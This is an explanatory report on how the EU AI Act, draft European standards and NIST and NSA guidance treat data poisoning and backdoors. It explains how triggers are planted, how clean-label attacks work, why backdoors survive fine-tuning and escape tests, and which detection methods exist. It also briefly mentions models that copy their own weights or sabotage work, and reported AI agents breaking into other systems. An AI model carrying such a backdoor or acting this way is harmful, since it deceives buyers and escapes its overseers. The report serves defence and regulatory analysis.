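# How standards and regulations treat data poisoning and backdoors in AI models

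## What are data poisoning and backdoors, and what could a supplier promise about them?

Data poisoning is tampering with an AI model's training data to change how the model behaves. Model poisoning has the same aim but involves tampering with the model's weights, code or pre-trained components. Either can leave a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase, a patch of pixels or a style of writing. Without the trigger, the model works as its buyer expects.

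The first known poisoning attacks were on security software, a generator of worm signatures in 2006 and a spam filter in 2008, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Backdoors in neural networks date from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which described a classifier of US street signs that labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever it had a special sticker on it. Poisoning and backdoors have since become a concern in law and purchasing as well as research, because most organisations now buy AI models or build on models that somebody else trained. Lawmakers, standards bodies and security agencies have begun to tell suppliers, meaning whoever develops a model or AI system and passes it to others, what to do about these attacks.

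### From a planted phrase to a misfiled letter

Suppose an insurer buys a document classifier that labels each incoming claim letter "routine", for automatic payment, or "review", for a human investigator. The supplier trains it on 50,000 old letters, each already labeled by a clerk. The model is a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm runs a letter through the model, compares the model's label with the clerk's, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model has learned to use whatever features of the letters predict the labels.

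Suppose an attacker adds 200 letters to the training data. Each describes a claim that a clerk would have sent to an investigator, but contains the phrase "per the amber schedule" and is labeled "routine". No other letter contains that phrase, so it predicts "routine" perfectly in the training data, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to use it. The training procedure has no way to distinguish this planted pattern from a genuine one. Vassilev and colleagues cite a formal result that, without some further assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

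The insurer tests the finished model on 2,000 letters of its own, and the model agrees with the clerks on 94 per cent of them. A clean model would have scored about the same. None of the 2,000 letters contains the phrase, so the test never triggers the backdoor. Even if one letter had contained it, the extra error would have lowered the score by only 0.05 percentage points. Months later a fraudster files an inflated claim with "per the amber schedule" in the second paragraph. The model labels it "routine" and the insurer pays.

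The figures in that story are invented, but researchers have built classifiers that behave this way. In *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, Liu and Zou (2026) poisoned two language models, each with seven billion weights, on five tasks, including sorting news by topic and spotting toxic comments. They used four families of trigger, including odd words and inserted sentences. The poisoned classifiers chose the right label for clean text 84.0 to 96.8 per cent of the time. When the text contained the trigger, they chose the attacker's label at least 98.7 per cent of the time. Liu and Zou planted these backdoors in public test datasets, so the results show what an attacker can achieve but don't measure how often such attacks happen.

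An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the model to keep scoring well on clean data. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small language models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong one, but to agree with the user when the question began with "Quartz ledger:". Khilar judges such an attack by how often the trigger works and how accurate the model stays without it. An attack with a reliable trigger still fails if it ruins that accuracy, because the owner would notice the drop.

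Poisoning meant only to make a model useless, which NIST calls availability poisoning, causes a large drop in accuracy. Vassilev and colleagues note that standard performance metrics usually reveal it. A rule that asked only for an accuracy figure would therefore usually catch this kind of poisoning but miss subtler attacks that leave accuracy largely unchanged.

### Who might do the planting

An outsider can poison a model without access to the supplier if the supplier gathers data from places that anyone can write to. Developers of large models collect text from across the web, and some public datasets are just lists of web addresses to download from. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can buy some of the domains on such a list and replace the pages. The later stages of training are also exposed because they may draw examples and ratings from large numbers of people. A large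 dataset gives little protection, since Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of documents an attacker needs hardly grows with the size of the dataset.

Outsiders often cannot choose the labels, but they can still plant a backdoor with a clean-label attack. In the insurer's case, a fraudster would spend years sending in small, honest claims that all contained the phrase and were correctly marked "routine", until the model learned to treat the phrase itself as a sign of a routine claim. Such attacks typically need more poisoned examples, but they are more realistic.

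An insider, such as an employee or contractor with write access, can change letters, labels, training code or finished weights directly. *AI Data Security* (2025), an advisory that the US National Security Agency wrote with five partner agencies, tells anyone who acquires data to guard it against insiders from the moment it arrives.

The classifier's supplier probably took a general language model that another company had trained and adapted it to claim letters, a step known as fine-tuning. The supplier could then inherit a backdoor planted by that company, or by somebody posing as a helpful contributor on a download site, even if its own 50,000 letters were clean. Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor. Gu and his co-authors retrained their street-sign network for another task, and the trigger still reduced accuracy by 25 per cent on average. That was a small image network from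 2017, but Vassilev and colleagues cite later work in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training.

The last candidate is the supplier itself. This was the original worry in *BadNets*, where a customer pays someone else to train a network and gets back one that does very well on the customer's own validation samples and badly on inputs the trainer chose. A dishonest supplier has more ways to attack than anyone else. It can poison the training data, alter the training code, or build the backdoor into the network's structure.

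When an outsider, an insider or a bad upstream model introduces the problem, the supplier is a victim with its own reasons to find it. When the supplier is the attacker, every record of how the model was made comes from the party with a motive to falsify it. Some rules are not written for that case. *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft standard from the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC numbered prEN 18282, aims at resilience against "unauthorized third parties", which would not ordinarily include the supplier.

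### Five promises

A rule meant to protect the insurer can require the supplier to follow good processes, record provenance, pass tests, sign an attestation, or guarantee that no backdoor exists. Many rules require several of these at once, but a supplier can meet one requirement while failing another.

A promise of good process covers how the supplier works. The classifier's supplier would promise to limit who can edit the letters, have a second clerk check a sample of the labels, vet new sources, and have a plan for responding if a poisoned letter is found. These steps make a backdoor less likely, but the promise doesn't cover whether the finished model has one. The patient fraudster's letters, for instance, would pass the label check because their labels are correct.

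Recorded provenance means that the supplier keeps a record of where each letter came from, who labelled it and what changed afterwards. The usual tools are cryptographic. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file gives a different code, so a supplier that stores the hash of every letter can show that nobody has altered one since. The NSA and its partners recommend a signed ledger that lets people add entries but not quietly remove them, so that no single person can tamper with the data unseen. This makes tampering harder for an insider who arrives after the recording starts. It does not reveal a letter that was poisoned before it reached the supplier, because the stored hash was computed from the poisoned version and will continue to match. Provenance can still help investigators trace a discovered backdoor to its source and find what else came from it.

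Tests are about the model. Here the content of the promise depends on which test the supplier ran and which threshold it had to meet. "At least 93 per cent agreement with the clerks on 2,000 unseen letters" is a perfectly good acceptance criterion for usefulness, and the backdoored classifier meets it. A test aimed at backdoors would have to insert candidate phrases into letters and watch whether the label flips, and the difficulty lies in guessing the phrase. Language models split text into tokens, pieces of a word or so in length, and the main model in Khilar's study has a vocabulary of 49,152 of them. "Quartz ledger:" takes up four. The number of possible four-token sequences is

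49,152⁴ ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁸,

which at a billion trials a second would take about 185 years to work through, and the auditor does not know that the length is four. Practical detectors avoid blind search by looking for traces that a trigger leaves in a model's weights or behaviour, with success that varies a good deal with the model and the attacker. A supplier that promises to have run one has promised something, though less than the word "tested" may suggest to the insurer.

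An attestation is a signed statement. The NSA and its partners advise organisations to consider requiring one from whoever provides a dataset or model, stating that it is free from *known* compromised data. For the classifier, this would be a signed letter in which the supplier's chief executive states that the company knows of no poisoned data in the model's training. An attestation makes somebody accountable, but because it covers only known problems, a supplier that never looked could honestly sign it. A buyer who wants more has to ask for the evidence behind it, and the supplier is then making a promise about process, provenance or tests.

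The insurer would most like a guarantee that no phrase, of any length, makes this classifier mislabel a fraudulent claim. Nobody can currently guarantee that for a model of ordinary size, and there are theoretical reasons to doubt that a general method will appear. Khilar summarises cryptographic work on the question. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain two-layer networks, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect even with access to every weight, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. Bogdanov and colleagues obtained a stronger result for one class of deeper networks, where even an auditor with unlimited computing power cannot detect the backdoor.

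It is unsettled how widely these proofs apply, because they cover only particular kinds of network and assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. A dishonest supplier or upstream maker could do that, but someone who can only plant material on web pages could not. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that, when an attacker has to work through poisoned training data, a trigger simple enough for the model to learn from examples is also simple enough for an auditor to reconstruct from the weights. So an auditor may, in principle, be able to detect a backdoor planted by the insurer's fraudster but not one planted by its supplier.

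Weaker guarantees exist. Some defences split the training data into separate parts, train a model on each and let the models vote, so a handful of poisoned examples can corrupt only a few of the votes. This puts a mathematical bound on the influence of a limited number of poisoned examples, but only if the supplier follows the procedure. Consistent with these limits, prEN 18282 states that it provides no guarantee against all possible attacks.

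### One term, several definitions

Standards and regulations do not all mean the same thing by "poisoning". Vassilev and colleagues use the term for attacks at the training stage. In data poisoning, an adversary inserts or modifies training samples, and in model poisoning, the adversary controls the model and its parameters. They classify tampering with documents that a finished model looks up during use as indirect prompt injection.

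The definition in prEN 18282 is wider. It covers data used to train the model and expressly includes data used during inference, when the model produces an output, or during retrieval, when it fetches stored documents to work from. CEN-CENELEC adapted this wording from a draft international standard, ISO/IEC 27090. However, prEN 18282 is not quite consistent. Its scope clause refers only to attempts to manipulate the training dataset, and it has a separate entry for indirect prompt injection, which also covers retrieved material.

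That narrower phrase comes from the EU AI Act. Article 15(5), quoted in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), ties data poisoning to "the training data set" and model poisoning to "pre-trained components used in training". The security agencies' advisory is broader, covering both the data used to train an AI system and the data used to operate it.

Suppose the insurer's classifier also fetches the five most similar old letters from an archive before it decides, and a fraudster plants a forged letter there. The weights never change, and this is not poisoning in NIST's terms, but it is under the draft standard's definition. A supplier who reports that it "tested for data poisoning" could truthfully be using either meaning. The scope of model poisoning is similarly unclear. If an intruder swaps the finished classifier's weights on the download server, the act fits NIST's account of modifying a trained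 model to add malicious functions. It fits less clearly with the Act's wording about components used in training, though the Act's list also includes "model flaws", which may cover it.

### The main instruments

The documents also differ in legal force. The EU AI Act is law, cited in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of 13 June 2024. A European standard is voluntary, but once the European Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a manufacturer that follows it counts as complying with the corresponding legislation, according to a Commission reply on the European Ombudsman's website.

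The draft prEN 18282 was not yet harmonised when it went out for enquiry, the round of comments from national members and the public. CEN's catalogue record, *prEN 18282* (2026), marks it "Not Harmonized" and gives 7 May 2026 as the date it was submitted to enquiry. DIN's listing, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July 2026 as the last day for public comment in Germany. The next step may be short, because a temporary measure described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) lets a draft with a positive enquiry skip the formal vote.

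| Instrument | Issuer | Date | Addressed to | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Parliament and Council | 13 June 2024 | Suppliers ("providers") of AI systems and general-purpose models, among others | Yes, from its dates of application |
| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC | Draft, May 2026 | Suppliers of high-risk AI systems; others may use it | No; legal effect only if finished and cited in the Official Journal |
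| *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2) | NIST | March 2025 | People who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems | No; voluntary |
| *AI Data Security* | NSA and five partner agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK | May 2025 | Mainly organisations that use AI systems | No; advisory |
| Procurement laws and contract clauses | Individual governments | Varies | Government agencies and the firms that sell to them | Yes, through the law or the contract |

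## What does the EU AI Act require of suppliers?

The EU AI Act deals with poisoning mainly through two articles. Article 15(5) requires suppliers of high-risk AI systems to address attacks that include data poisoning and model poisoning. Article 55 requires suppliers of the most capable general-purpose AI models to give those models adequate cybersecurity protection, though it does not mention poisoning. The Act does not specifically require other suppliers to guard against backdoors.

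The insurer's supplier is probably outside both. An AI system counts as high-risk if it has a use listed in Annex III, or if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an outside assessment under EU product law. For insurance, Annex III lists only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health cover, which does not obviously include sorting claim letters. But if the supplier sold the same classifier to a public benefits office to decide which applications for housing aid to pay without a human check, the classifier would be high-risk, because Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to grant or refuse essential benefits. Article 15(5) would then apply to its response to "per the amber schedule".

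### Dates after the 2026 Omnibus

As of December 2026, Article 15(5) does not yet bind anyone. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review reported that the omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. The dates that matter for poisoning are now as follows.

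| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on suppliers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties, including by fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
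| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A high-risk system that is on the market before the new duties start to apply to it is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Under a recital of the Omnibus, selling one unit in time also exempts later units of the same type and model. If the classifier's supplier sold a single copy in November 2027, it could keep selling that design to private buyers without meeting Article 15, but the version for the benefits office would have to comply by August 2030. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining the model on new letters counts as a significant change. Recital 177 of the original Act equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which suggests that the answer depends on whether the retraining affects compliance.

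### Article 15(5), phrase by phrase

The European Commission's *Article 15* page sets out a general duty for high-risk systems to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter ..." by exploiting system vulnerabilities. A backdoor fits this description well, since the fraudster who types the phrase exploits a weakness in the system to change its output. The duty sounds stricter than the one in Article 15(4) on ordinary errors and faults, which requires systems only to be "as resilient as possible".

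The Act requires technical solutions to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a system that sorts housing applications need not have the same defences as one that identifies suspects in a crowd.

The article also requires solutions for weaknesses specific to AI to include, "where appropriate", measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components used in training. The same list includes inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and "model flaws". The Act defines none of the five verbs. For the benefits classifier, prevention could mean restricting who can edit the training letters, and detection could mean checking both the letters and the finished model for signs of a trigger. The supplier could respond by suspending automatic payments, and resolve the problem by removing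 the planted letters and retraining. Controlling for an attack might mean limiting the damage from undetected poisoning, for example by having a caseworker check a random sample of applications the model marks "routine".

Article 15 sets no minimum level of resistance to data poisoning or backdoors. Suppliers must declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but does not mention cybersecurity by name. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the level of cybersecurity for which the supplier tested the system, but the supplier can choose how to express that level.

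Recital 76 explains the purpose of the article without adding a binding duty. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it describes training data sets and trained models as "AI specific assets" that attackers can exploit, along with the underlying computing infrastructure. Under the recital, suppliers should take "suitable measures, such as security controls". This supports treating an unprotected data store or model repository as part of the same problem as the poisoned letters. The recital does not explain how a supplier should look for a backdoor in a model it has already trained.

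### If an employee or the supplier plants the backdoor

The Act does not define "unauthorised third parties". The phrase clearly covers an outsider who poisons a web page or breaks into the supplier's server, but it is less clear whether it covers people inside the company.

Spain's AI supervisory agency interprets the term "unauthorised third party" broadly. Its non-binding cybersecurity guide (AESIA, 2025) counts "internal third parties with inadequate functions" as unauthorised. The phrase seems to mean staff who act outside their role, so a salesperson who alters training labels would be an unauthorised third party. It is less clear whether the term covers a data scientist who edits labels as part of her job and uses that access to add the amber letters, because she works for the supplier and has permission to change the data.

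One argument for covering an employee who plants a trigger is that the company authorised her only to correct labels. Another is that the sentence on data poisoning refers to attacks on the training data without saying who carries them out. But a court could read that sentence as filling in the general duty, which concerns only third parties. No court has decided the question, because the article does not yet apply. A cautious supplier would include its own staff in its threat analysis, since the controls that stop an intruder from secretly editing training data also help against an employee.

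Article 15(5) fits badly when the supplier itself plants the backdoor. A supplier can hardly be an unauthorised third party to its own development process, and it makes little sense to require it to take measures against its own attack. The article could still apply in two ways. First, if a stranger learns the phrase and uses it, the system has failed to resist an unauthorised third party, whoever created the weakness. Second, the Act does not say whose authorisation counts. If it is the buyer's, a supplier that secretly steers decisions after the sale could be unauthorised, because the benefits office never agreed to it. This second reading is plausible but untested.

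Other provisions do not depend on the attacker's identity:

- Article 15(1) requires appropriate accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life. A classifier that changes its answer on a secret cue does not perform consistently.
- Article 9 requires the supplier to identify and manage known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A supplier that planted a backdoor knows about it.
- Article 13 requires instructions that disclose known circumstances affecting the system's accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity.
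- Article 11 requires technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. Under Article 99(5), giving authorities misleading information in reply to a request can bring a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The bans in Article 5 already apply, but they would cover only special cases, such as a chatbot whose trigger makes it deceive users into seriously harmful decisions. Once the high-risk duties apply, a supplier that plants a backdoor in its own high-risk system would very probably break the law, though an authority would have to prove it largely from the supplier's own records.

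### How a supplier shows that it complies

The benefits classifier's supplier would begin with a risk management system under Article 9, which runs throughout the product's life. It must list the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, adopt measures against them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds it has defined in advance. The Act therefore requires an acceptance criterion, but the supplier sets it. Unless the risk analysis identifies poisoning and leads to a separate test, that criterion may cover only accuracy.

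Article 10, on data governance, requires suppliers to examine where their data came from and how they labelled and cleaned it. The data must also be, "to the best extent possible", free of errors. The 200 planted letters contain errors in the ordinary sense, because a clerk would have labelled them "review", but the patient fraudster's letters from the previous section do not. Article 10 is mainly about data quality and bias, so a data set can satisfy much of it and still contain well-made poison.

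The supplier records all this in its technical documentation. Annex IV requires the documentation to cover the provenance of the training data, labelling procedures, cleaning methods, any third-party pre-trained systems used, signed test reports and cybersecurity measures. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form, which the Omnibus extends to somewhat larger "small mid-cap" companies. Under Article 18, the supplier must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market.

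Finally, the supplier carries out or commissions a conformity assessment, signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. Depending on the type of system, the assessment may involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses other than biometrics, including benefits, hiring, credit and education | The supplier |
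| Biometric systems in Annex III | The supplier, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body |
| Products under the laws in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product law requires, often a notified body |
| Machinery | Depends on machinery law, into which the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements by August 2028 |

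For the benefits classifier, the supplier checks its own quality management system and documentation, and confirms that its development process matches the documentation. No outsider has to inspect the letters or the weights before the office starts using the classifier.

When a notified body takes part, Annex VII gives it full access to the training, validation and testing data, and it can demand further tests or run its own. If those steps prove insufficient, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. If the training data doesn't meet the Act's requirements, the supplier must retrain the system before applying again. The European Parliament and Council kept these powers for AI in regulated products, along with an existing limit on self-assessment. Where product law lets a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards, it can do so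 only if it has also applied standards or common specifications covering all the Act's high-risk requirements, including cybersecurity.

Suppliers can also meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 through the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security of hardware and software products. Under a paragraph that the Omnibus adds to Article 42 of the AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the relevant conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting those requirements. This route does not appear to let suppliers avoid the AI-specific list, even though general software rules contain little about training data. One of the conditions is that the manufacturer's declaration must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires, and under recital 77 of the AI Act the risk assessment should consider data poisoning.

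The Omnibus also requires the Commission to identify, by 2 August 2027, cases where the AI Act's requirements can be limited because product laws already give equal or better protection. These limits could affect Article 15 for some products, but they must not lower the overall level of protection.

### Models and components from other companies

The classifier's supplier adapted a language model that somebody else trained, but under the Act the supplier remains responsible for the whole high-risk system. To meet that responsibility, it needs information from the model's maker. Article 25(4) requires the two to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the supplier needs. The Omnibus added "AI model" to the list of things this duty covers, which removed any doubt that it applies to cases like this. It also made breaches of the duty punishable by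 fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

The duty does not extend to tools, services, processes or components that a third party offers to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models. A small image model offered under such a licence on a public download site is the kind of starting point that *BadNets* poisoned, and its maker would have no duty to the system's supplier under this article. The system's supplier would have to examine the model itself or accept the risk, and defend that choice in its own documentation.

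A company that turns another company's ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes the supplier under the Act. The original supplier must then provide adequate documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. The original supplier can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. If so, a buyer who makes the change anyway would have no right under this article to the material it needs to look for a backdoor.

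AESIA recommends contract clauses on periodic security audits, certification, vulnerability testing with repair deadlines, confidentiality, and incident response plans. These are sensible terms for buying software, but the guide's sample clauses do not mention the origin of the training data or changes to the weights, which a supplier worried about poisoning would also want the contract to cover.

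### What "where appropriate" demands

The phrase "where appropriate" in Article 15(5) gives suppliers some freedom, though lawyers disagree about how much. The law firm Lewis Silkin sees "some element of proportionality" in the obligation. A system that follows hand-written rules has no training data to poison, so its supplier could reasonably leave out measures against data poisoning. A supplier that trains only on its own private records faces less danger from outsiders than one that collects text from the web.

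The supplier decides what is appropriate for its own product, which is a concern because for most Annex III systems nobody else reviews that decision before sale. The Act does not specify which attacks to simulate, how many searches for a trigger are enough, or what detection rate is acceptable. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a legal and technical analysis of Articles 15 and 55, also finds problems in putting these provisions into practice.

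The best reply is that "where appropriate" does not make the list optional. The preceding sentence in the article ties the choice of measures to the circumstances and risks, and Article 9 obliges the supplier to analyse those risks and document the result. A supplier that leaves out a defence against poisoning should therefore be able to show where its risk analysis justifies the omission. The supplier of the benefits classifier would struggle to do so, because it trains on letters from the public and builds on another company's model. A flexible duty also stays useful longer than a fixed list of tests, because attacks change quickly. Under this reading, an authority has a written reason to examine, but still no measure of how good a defence must be.

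The draft standard prEN 18282 is meant to become a harmonised standard that could supply more detail. The amended Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. It sets no deadline for these guidelines, although separate guidelines on combining the Act with product laws are due by 1 August 2027.

Until then, the most detailed official advice on Article 15(5) from a national authority may be the guide from AESIA, which the agency intends to revise in light of the Omnibus. It asks suppliers to list the system's assets and everyone who can touch them, identify the weaknesses of each asset, and match every weakness with a control. For data poisoning, its controls include:

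- version control over data sources, so that the supplier can trace who changed what;
- outlier tests, which flag training examples that look unlike the rest;
- a method called RONI, "reject on negative impact", which discards data that makes the model less accurate;
- a comparison of each example's label with the labels of its nearest neighbours in the data.

RONI would probably keep the amber letters, because they barely affect the model's accuracy on clean letters. Comparing each letter with its neighbours has a better chance of catching them, since each planted letter describes a suspicious claim but is labelled "routine", while similar letters are labelled "review". This comparison would do little against the patient fraudster.

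The guide is weaker on backdoors that are already in a model, which the English version calls "rear doors". It recommends scanning the source code and libraries, testing the running software for security holes, and attacking the model with evasion (fooling it), inversion (recovering its training data) and extraction (copying it). These are useful, but a backdoor learned from data sits in the weights, where a code scanner would not be expected to find it, and none of the three attacks is designed to find a hidden trigger. Elsewhere the guide suggests STRIP, which perturbs inputs and observes how the results vary. An input containing a trigger tends to keep the attacker's label however much the rest of it changes. The guide applies STRIP to poisoned training data in an example about a biometric attendance system, but does not include it among the controls for backdoors.

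The guide recommends that suppliers list in the user manual the weaknesses associated with the training data and the control applied to each. With such a list, the benefits office could at least see whether the supplier had considered poisoned labels or only corrupted files.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The language model inside the classifier may come under a different part of the Act. Suppliers of general-purpose AI models must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The information for those companies includes the type and provenance of the training data and how the supplier curated it. Suppliers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless the model poses systemic risk. These general duties do not cover cybersecurity.

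Article 55 adds duties for suppliers of models with systemic risk, meaning those whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Suppliers must evaluate these models, including by adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the models and their physical infrastructure.

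Recital 115 lists the threats behind the last of these duties as accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, the circumvention of safety measures, cyberattacks, unauthorised access and theft. It suggests securing "model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets". The duty would cover an intruder who edits the weights or the stored training data. It fits less well when an attacker buys an expired web domain and fills it with poisoned pages, because the attacker has not broken into anything. The duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks fits that attack better, provided that the backdoor could cause harm on a large enough scale. That duty covers risks arising from the model's development and does not mention third parties, so a dangerous backdoor planted by the supplier itself would fall more naturally under Article 55 than under Article 15(5).

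The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes these duties in more detail. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports. The code's Safety and Security chapter is for suppliers of models with systemic risk.

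Under the chapter, each signatory should set a security goal that names the attackers it intends to resist, including outsiders and insiders. To meet it, signatories should control access to unreleased weights, keep track of copies and test their own defences. The measures against insiders, which are the most relevant here, include background checks on people who can read or change the weights, training to recognise insider threats, isolated environments for running models, and checks of the training data for signs of tampering. The chapter also treats models as possible insiders that might copy their own weights or sabotage work.

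The security commitment in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice mainly covers theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Its long list of security measures includes one check for tampered data, with no method or threshold, and does not include searching the finished model for triggers. A supplier might find a backdoor during the broader evaluations that the chapter requires, but those evaluations measure dangerous capabilities and tendencies, and a model with a hidden trigger can look normal in them. The commitment also exempts any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already free to download. This exemption makes sense for theft, because a thief gains little from a weaker model, but less sense for poisoning, because a company that builds on the weaker model would still inherit any backdoor.

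Following the Code does not prove compliance. The Omnibus notes that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and, unlike harmonised standards, give no presumption of conformity. To show how they meet their duties, suppliers can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information under Article 91. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, and can ask for access to the model through an interface or other technical means, including source code. It can request corrective measures under Article 93. It can also fine a supplier up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

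The AI Office also supervises many AI systems whose supplier made the underlying general-purpose model. For these systems, the Omnibus lets it enter business premises in the EU, examine records, order access to the system and require a supplier to preserve data. National authorities remain responsible for most other high-risk systems. They will be able to obtain training data from suppliers and, as a last resort, source code. Any of these powers could help investigators trace a suspected backdoor, but authorities would normally use them after a complaint, an incident or other grounds for suspicion.

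The AI Office sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and adds that suppliers of models with systemic risk received extra questions on Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

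Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that the security questions were mainly about how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model. The Commission also asked about access for outside evaluators, the handling of their recommendations, and monitoring after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright and summaries of training data.

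In October, Euronews linked the security requests to incidents that summer in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews report, says the AI Office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers those incidents. These published accounts of the requests do not mention data poisoning or backdoors, but some of the answers may still be relevant, because a company that cannot identify who has access to its weights cannot rule out that somebody has changed them.

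## What do the European technical standards tell suppliers to do and test?

The European standard that deals most directly with poisoning is prEN 18282, a cybersecurity standard for AI systems that CEN and CENELEC are writing to support Article 15(5) of the AI Act. A supplier that follows it uses the circumstances of its system to identify vulnerabilities, threats and risks, then chooses measures, tests them and documents the result. Data poisoning and model poisoning each have their own clause. In early December 2026 the standard was apparently still a draft, so it had no legal effect. ETSI, Europe's standards body for telecommunications, has published a finished standard on AI security, EN 304 223, but following it gives a supplier no legal advantage under the Act.

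### What following a harmonised standard does in law

Article 15(5) sets a goal but does not prescribe a method, which a harmonised standard supplies. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) explains how such standards gain legal effect under the AI Act. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write the standards, then compares each finished text with its request. If the text satisfies the requirements it is meant to cover, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. From then on, high-risk systems built to the standard have a presumption of conformity with those requirements.

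The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements of the Act that a standard covers, so CEN and CENELEC must describe in each standard which ones those are. In prEN 18282, that description is in Annex ZA.

An authority can overturn the presumption. Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience Act standards are open for comment* (2026) describes the same mechanism under the EU's product security law, where a regulator treats the product as compliant "unless someone shows otherwise". Suppose the supplier of the benefits classifier follows prEN 18282 once it is finished and cited, and the model still contains the "amber schedule" backdoor. An authority would have to start by assuming that the supplier had met Article 15(5). Finding the trigger phrase might not be enough to overturn that assumption, because the article requires appropriate measures, not a model free of backdoors.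 The authority would probably also need to show that the supplier had applied the standard badly or that the standard itself fell short.

A supplier can meet the article without following prEN 18282, but it then has to show that its own methods are good enough.

The standards would give suppliers more detailed instructions and could also remove an outside check on biometric systems. Once the Commission has cited standards for all the relevant requirements, including cybersecurity, a biometric supplier that fully applies them could assess itself instead of having a notified body inspect its data and model.

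| Standard | Issuer | Latest known status | Presumption of conformity with the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | CEN and CENELEC | Cited in the Official Journal, October 2026 | Yes, with Article 17 only |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | CEN and CENELEC | Draft; national comment periods ended in July 2026 | No |
| EN 304 223, cybersecurity | ETSI | Published January 2026 | No |
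| ISO/IEC 27090, AI security | ISO and IEC | Draft, as of May 2026 | No |

### Where the draft stands

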